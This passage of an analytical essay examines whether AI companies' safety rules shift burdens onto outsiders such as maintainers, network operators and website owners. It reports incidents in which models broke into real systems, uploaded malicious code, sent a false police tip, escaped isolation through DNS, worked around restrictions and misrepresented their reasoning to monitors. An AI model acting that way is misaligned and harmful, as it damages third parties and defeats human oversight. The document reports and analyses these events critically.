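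The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the testers looked at high and critical findings across 48 projects, while Stenberg judged one project by its own definition of a security problem. Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94.2% also depends on who judges the findings. It covers only those that outside firms reviewed, and it counts a bug as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or sees no reason to fix it. The rate is therefore a fair measure of whether the model finds real bugs, but a poor one of how much of a maintainer's time the reports waste.

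Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck erred in the other direction when it took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same bugs first. Internal duplicates are hardly better for maintainers, since Anthropic had already reported many of them to maintainers.

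Most of these reports are a side effect of progress in AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. A month earlier, Axios reported that one project had stopped paying rewards for bugs to discourage automated submissions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). These reports came from many people using many tools, and maintainers would have received them even if Anthropic had no disclosure policy.

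### Thirty days to fix a flaw

Anthropic does, however, set deadlines for maintainers. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish after a fixed period, whether or not a fix is ready. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would shorten this period for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the changes:

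| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. This is a good argument if attackers often rediscover flaws. If they have a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, they would find it within three months about 6% of the time, so publishing it unfixed after one month would usually give them something they would have missed. If the monthly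 chance is 20%, they would find it within three months almost half the time, and a longer silence protects users much less.

Nobody has good figures for this chance. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which suggests the chance may still be low, but the count leaves out attacks nobody noticed. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, is moving to the same limit more slowly. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Maintainers who deal with Google will therefore have a year longer to prepare for the 30-day limit.

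Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* softens the rule. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending one project a large number of reports, includes a suggested fix when it has one, and generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. Unchecked reports from OSS Scanner carry no compulsory deadline. These concessions should help large projects that respond to reports. They do less for a volunteer who is ill or on holiday for a month, because a flaw could be made public while the project's users still have no fix.

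Legislators have also given maintainers new duties. Since 11 September, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required "stewards" of open-source software (organisations that support particular projects) to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, although it exempts them from penalties. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that this requirement took effect three weeks after Anthropic announced new help for open-source security.

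### Network operators

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, which helped them decide what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

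Operators now have to find every place where they use the older methods, replace the software and sometimes the hardware, and issue new keys. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing the same with their own systems. They had planned to finish in several years' time but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Both companies can afford this more easily than a town's water utility can.

The government, not any AI company's rule, set the timetable for sensitive networks. But the discovery came from testing models before release, which is a safety practice, so the companies' safety work created urgent work for others. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, correctly, that the weaknesses "have always existed". This places the source of the trouble in mathematics instead of in their research, much as the scientists Gieryn studied located danger outside the laboratory. But a weakness that nobody knows about does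 no harm. The companies' real defence is that somebody else would have found the weaknesses, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

Operators were also already going to pay for most of this change. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that it would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. The AI companies' discovery adds the cost of doing the work in a hurry. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old ones. Green's exception was if AI undermined the newer methods too.

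The companies are withholding their methods, which protects operators who have not yet switched. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how long operators went without a warning.

### DNA manufacturers

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. They promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A designed protein exists only on a computer until someone makes the DNA that encodes it, so the provider is a natural checkpoint. The provider compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and asks questions about the customer if there is a match.

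Of these cases, this one comes closest to a field writing a rule that relies on a neighbouring field's labour, much as the 1975 rules relied on bacterial geneticists to build disabled strains. The designers stayed free to design, but they also restricted themselves by giving up any cheaper supplier that doesn't screen. The largest providers had already been screening voluntarily since their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, formed in 2009. A provider that screens has higher costs than one that doesn't, so a promise of business from leading scientists helps screening providers survive.

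Protein designers' own progress has made screening harder. A team led from Microsoft (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on a patch that raised detection to about 97% of the variants most likely to be harmful. Providers still have to install each patch and investigate any extra alarms.

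Providers can now do the computer search for free with SecureDNA or the Common Mechanism, two screening tools run by nonprofits. Most of the remaining cost is staff time. In a hypothetical case where the software flags one order in 200 and a specialist costing $80 an hour needs an hour to clear it, screening adds 40 cents to the average order. Providers can easily pass that on to customers. A small provider without such a specialist would find the cost harder to absorb, because it would have to hire one for a handful of alarms a year.

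### Mathematicians

The extra work that mathematicians now face comes from AI systems that can write papers and prove theorems, not from safety rules. arXiv, the server where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter from 1 October and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

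The field that receives the papers wrote this limit, which has its own drawbacks. It counts all papers, whether or not AI helped with them, so a productive mathematician who never uses a language model also has to wait. The limit is crude, but moderators don't need to guess who used AI.

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. When a company publishes a proof and moves on to the next problem, mathematicians are left to work out what the proof means.

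Part of this work is checking. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but Green's blog *Cryptography Engineering* (2026) notes that people often still have to check that the theorem as written is the one intended. Mathematicians had been growing gloomier about AI for some time. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, and Ilka Agricola, who heads its publishing committee, described much of what AI was doing to the subject as "a total mess" in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

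The medallists' declaration puts understanding above solving, a view mathematicians held before computers threatened their reputations. A sceptic could call the declaration boundary-work, because it came just as machines were overtaking people at solving problems, and many of the medallists became famous by solving hard ones. But William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had already argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the point of mathematics was human understanding.

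### Website owners

People who run websites never agreed to take part in AI companies' tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its strongest models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. One model uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

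The models ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products because the tests were meant to show what the models could do. This exemption for safety research was reasonable only as long as the test environment was isolated, and when that isolation failed, people who had no part in the tests bore the risk.

Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police told reporters that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was "unacceptable".

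Anthropic called the impact minimal, and one piece of spam was probably little trouble for the police. The delay is more worrying, because until Anthropic noticed the problem, only the websites' owners could have caught it, and no rule had assigned them that task. Anthropic's precautions were too weak and left the public with the risk, but they did not overburden another group as a burden-shifting line does.

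After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This moves the burden back to the company, whose researchers now have to build imitation websites or learn less about how their models behave on real ones. It is also a clear case of least-cost avoidance, because one company can disconnect its tests far more easily than millions of website owners can prepare for them.

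### Is an early warning enough?

AI companies have a stronger defence for leaving safety work to others when only those others can do it. For example, only a project's maintainers can accept a patch, and only a network's operator can replace its keys. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If such attacks are coming whatever the signatories do, warning potential targets such as hospitals now is better than saying nothing.

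Besides warning others or staying silent, a company can release its models later or do more of the work itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) set the August letter beside the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and noted that OpenAI had admitted only the day before the letter that it could have reacted sooner. A company's warning about other people's defences is less convincing when its own containment has just failed.

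Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company first gave its strongest models to a small group of defenders, and that the version it released widely, Claude Fable 5, blocks work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave up sales by imposing these restrictions. How much protection the delay provided depends on how soon attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. If they could get one within weeks, even a long delay would have protected few people, but if it would take them a year, each extra month of delay would have given maintainers another month to fix flaws.

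The least-cost argument also applies to less of the work than it seems to. Someone has to find each flaw, check it and fix it, and fixing is the only step that clearly takes a maintainer less effort than anyone else. Anthropic has the models, the test results and contracts with six security firms, so it should usually be able to weed out false alarms with less effort than a volunteer. The company says it doesn't have enough human reviewers, but that is a weak reason to pass the checking to people who have even less time. Making the scanner voluntary mostly answers this objection, since projects can pause it or leave, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports.

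### Who pays

Anthropic has offered maintainers real help. In March it joined six other companies, including OpenAI and Google, in giving $12.5 million to open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for groups that help maintainers find and fix flaws.

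The $35 million is in credits for using Claude. These probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they bring it new users. Maintainers can use the credits to scan code and draft patches, but the credits don't pay for maintainers' time or, as TNW put it, "Credits are not maintainers." By contrast, Anthropic has plenty of staff and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), although many of these may have been easier to fix than a bug in somebody else's code.

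Paying maintainers to check the reports would not be expensive. If each of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly took two hours to check, and maintainers were paid $75 an hour, the total cost would be about $480,000, or 1.4% of the value of the credits. The money would not increase the number of people who know the code, but it might let some of those people take time off other paid work.

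Network operators have had less help. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, said on 2 December that they were working to help organisations and governments make the switch, but they named no sum. The big cloud providers among them will probably do part of the work for their customers, while organisations that run their own old equipment will have to pay for most of the work themselves.

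Anthropic could also pay maintainers a fixed amount for every report they reject. At $150 a report, the 19 that curl rejected would have cost the company $2,850. The payments would give Anthropic a reason to filter its reports better, which the credits and the new deadlines do not. A few maintainers might reject good reports for the money, but that would leave their own users exposed.

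## What the pattern predicts about AI companies' self-governance

If people who write safety rules tend to favour themselves, AI companies' rules should favour the companies in ways outsiders can check. The table lists six predictions, each with the historical case it is based on and a result that would count against it. These predictions are weaker tests than real forecasts because most of the evidence was already public by December 2026.

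| Prediction | Historical basis | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines sit just beyond the authors' current work | Influenza researchers paused their H5N1 experiments after finishing the two disputed studies | A company restricts models it already has |
| Companies define misuse by others more sharply than their own conduct | The 1982 panel on science and security blamed spies and equipment sales | Equally specific rules for staff and internal systems |
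| Companies restrict release more than internal use | In 1940 physicists withheld papers but continued their experiments | Research stops while products stay on sale |
| Companies reword thresholds as they approach them | Some Asilomar organisers wanted voluntary guidelines just as the biotechnology industry took off | The wording stays fixed as models improve |
| Costs to outsiders go uncounted | Laboratory technicians had no voice at Asilomar | Companies publish estimates of those costs |
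| When self-regulation loses trust, governments draw blunter lines | The 2025 order on dangerous biology halted tuberculosis research | New laws follow the hazard more closely than company rules do |

### Lines just beyond current work

The early limits proposed for AI fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence of self-protection. The 2023 open letter exempted GPT-4, and the companies' first thresholds mostly described models that nobody had built. However, a threshold meant as a warning has to be set beyond existing models. A better test is what a company does when its own models reach the threshold.

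Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical", the top level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary. The company could have cited this as a reason to wait, but it applied its strictest security requirements to Astra. It also required new monitoring whenever it trained or tested a model with tools, if that model was at least as capable as its existing model Sol.

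Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In November it said it had met its threshold for automated research, but it based this on models it expected to build, so its current models were still just short of the threshold. Even so, the company was admitting that its present rate of progress was too fast for its ordinary precautions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for a further policy on the speed of research, which would cover the company's own daily work.

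The prediction describes the lines of 2023 well, but OpenAI's actions since August 2026 contradict it.

### Misuse by others and the company's own conduct

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows a direct comparison, because it lists what the company plans to do about each danger beside what it recommends for the whole industry. To guard against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to filter the model's answers, control access, and reward anyone who finds a way round the filters. AI systems inside the company might also sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. For that danger, Anthropic promises reports describing its models, its monitoring and the level of risk.

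The difference is greatest for the people in charge. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with full access could not use it to do catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic only recommends this for the industry and has not committed to it. Dividing up access would slow research somewhat, so competition is a partial excuse, but it is a poor reason to leave the chief executive unrestrained.

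There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic would monitor its own staff, too, through the logs it plans to keep. Its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, is more exact than its threshold for weapons, which refers to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Its firmest promises, however, are about other people's misuse.

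An innocent explanation is that misuse by outsiders is easier to test than misuse by executives. A company can measure how well people get round its filters, but nobody can run a similar contest to find out whether an executive would abuse a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding ways round the company's weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes the company ran between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

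The evidence supports the prediction for safeguards, though not for thresholds.

### Release and internal use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits the prediction that companies restrict release more than internal use. At the High level, a model needed safeguards only before release. At the Critical level, it also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Being stricter about release makes sense because released models have far more users, but an unreleased model can also do damage if it gets out.

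In July 2026 OpenAI began to restrict its own research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. After it emerged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Safety research moved to new secure systems first, but had to meet the same security requirements.

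The improvements were not enough. On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models while it strengthened its systems. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that ChatGPT and the company's public programming service kept running, and that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved. The pause lasted until 1 October. Research stopped while products stayed on sale, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

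OpenAI deserves credit for the pauses, although each one followed a failure, and stopping research for eleven days costs less revenue than shutting down ChatGPT would. Its response on 20 September was also slower than its August rules allow, if the alert was top priority. Under those rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours.

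In November OpenAI published broader rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divide a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's three reasons for strict controls on research: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers may run thousands of agents together, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Frontier training therefore runs without an internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

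The rules are looser in the middle stage. Once a model has passed its first review, staff can use it with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all of this use and admits that allowing it greatly changes the risk. It also wants written safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes fully rigorous arguments as an aspiration.

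Anthropic's latest decision fits the prediction better. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause leaves research free to continue, but Anthropic has also restricted research. It delayed the training of one model by at least six weeks and, according to 北京商报, halted nonessential training after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

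Employees at both companies have debated going further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want to stop training new models.

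One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would be the clearest example of what the pattern predicts, because the public would lose access while the companies kept the benefits for their own research. It would also do little to reduce the danger the sources described. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

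The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees they represent. Still, people who oppose releasing their employer's best product are arguing against their own financial interest, which makes them more believable than staff who call it safe. The sources also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

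OpenAI's conduct since July contradicts the prediction. For Anthropic the question is undecided.

### How thresholds changed as they came near

Revising a safety policy is not suspicious in itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updates as a shared feature of company policies, alongside commitments to halt development if safeguards are not ready. The important questions are when companies revise their policies and whether the changes loosen or tighten the rules.

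| Date | Revision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens an exception that lets it lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and removes the lower of two thresholds for automated research | Looser, though existing safeguards stay |
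| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling of the pace of progress as well as an observed one | Mixed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will extend its framework to cover training more fully | Stricter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI sets out safety reviews before staff use and before release | Stricter |

Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when its models were improving quickly. The largest change came in the February version, which removed the lower of two thresholds. GovAI describes that threshold as a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version turned that duty into a recommendation for the industry. Staff were already reporting large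 gains in output by March, so the company may well have been close to the threshold it had just removed.

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if safety measures fell behind, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. When the company dropped this commitment, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. GovAI points out that a footnote had already allowed exceptions. But a commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as dependent on rivals' actions. Both accounts may be right, since people often omit such exceptions when they describe a commitment.

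Researchers at GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not carry out. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold. Later events fit this argument. Less than nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

The threshold itself changed subtly. In February the company compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. By July it was also using the fastest sustained progress it had seen without much help from AI. Suppose progress averaged one unit a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 1.5 in the fastest stretch. Doubling would then require three units a year under the new baseline instead of two. But counting an expected doubling lets the company act sooner.

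AI progress multiplies, so even doubling its pace has a large effect. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple over some period, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the ninefold gain happens twice in that period, for an 81-fold gain. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told investors in November that it might rewrite the policy again.

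OpenAI changed its rules at a similar moment, but made them stricter. It announced the revision 11 days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also links the revision to Astra. The July break-in may have mattered more than the Critical threshold, because it had already embarrassed the company publicly.

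The evidence supports the prediction that companies reword thresholds as they approach them, but it doesn't show that they always do so to make things easier for themselves.

### Costs to outsiders

OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored. It also described great expense and delay to its research, but gave no figure for what the break-in had cost Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia or leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Staff at the affected organisations presumably had to investigate.

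Anthropic has given some attention to the burden on outsiders. It has offered open-source maintainers money and credits, and a footnote in its policy says that whoever decides which developers must make safety arguments should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Neither the offer nor the footnote includes an estimate of the burden.

The evidence supports the prediction only weakly, because it depends on something being absent from the companies' documents. A published estimate of what outsiders spend would be strong evidence against the prediction.

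### Blunter lines from governments

The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. The 2025 executive order restricted research far removed from the original dispute over dangerous viruses. But Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, even though many people distrusted the biologists.

Trust in the AI companies has suffered. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered laboratories' promises worthless. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

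Some existing laws are blunter than the companies' rules. European law relies on the computing power used in training, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's own framework does not depend on such legal thresholds. But that law dates from 2024, before the worst damage to the companies' reputations. So far, legislators have also built on the companies' policies more than they have replaced them.

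The prediction has not yet been confirmed or refuted. It would look much stronger if a serious accident led a government to ban broad classes of training regardless of what the models could do.

### Which conditions carry over

Six historical cases suggest that a field is more likely to govern itself when people can see the risk clearly, they expect clumsy regulation if they do nothing, the field is small enough to coordinate, gatekeepers such as journals help, and respected scientists support the effort. Asilomar and the physicists' secrecy around 1939 were the most successful of the six.

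AI companies now meet the condition that the risk be visible. OpenAI's pauses followed actual escapes, which suggests that this condition matters. Respected scientists support restraint, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who signed the July statement. Only a few companies train the strongest models, but any one of them can spoil an agreement, as the French physicists did in 1939. The threat of legislation is weaker because some of President Trump's advisers oppose advance approval of models, although Anthropic is asking Congress for a law.

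Of the conditions for self-governance, AI companies most clearly lack gatekeepers. The editor of the *Physical Review* could hold back a paper, and NIH could withhold a grant, but an AI company can announce its results on its own website and spend its investors' money. Chip makers and cloud providers might be able to act as gatekeepers, but they earn more when companies train larger models.

In 2015 Grace compared Asilomar with preparations for advanced AI, to see whether efforts with similarly poor prospects had ever succeeded. The AI risk seemed more novel than the biological one, and concern about it had less support from experts in the field. It was also at least 15 years away, so people preparing for it would get little feedback on whether their precautions worked. Grace judged the two risks about equally complex, since people in both debates relied on speculation outside their own expertise.

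AI researchers rarely led the effort in 2015, but the heads of the largest companies now call for restraint. Feedback can also now arrive within minutes, as it did on 20 September. That makes AI more like the biology of 1975, when researchers could at least test how well a bacterium survived.

The risks from AI are still novel. If an organism had escaped in 1975, doctors would have known to try quarantine and hospital care. OpenAI admits that, given the current state of research, it cannot rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during training, so it relies on containment. This is mostly ordinary computer security and, like the biologists' physical containment, would be useful even if the worst fears were wrong.

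### Limits of the comparison

The historical pattern comes from a few cases that people remember because they were dramatic. A field that quietly exempted its own dangerous work, or quietly gave it up, would not have held a famous conference about it, so nobody knows how common either outcome is.

The AI evidence comes mostly from two companies, which watch each other closely and often respond to the same events. Three of the six predictions hold up fairly well, but that is also the number one would expect if each had an even chance of coming true for unrelated reasons, so the score is little evidence for or against the theory. The details of each case are more useful, especially where a company did something that self-interest alone would not explain.

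Universities and companies also differ in what they can enforce. The scientists at Asilomar could not order a colleague to stop an experiment, but their guidelines reached laboratories around the world because many funders and governments adopted them. OpenAI can stop its own models in 35 seconds, but it has no power over Anthropic's. A biologist who waited a few months for a safer strain might lose credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waits can also lose customers and investors. A voluntary pause is therefore more expensive for the company and stronger evidence of concern.
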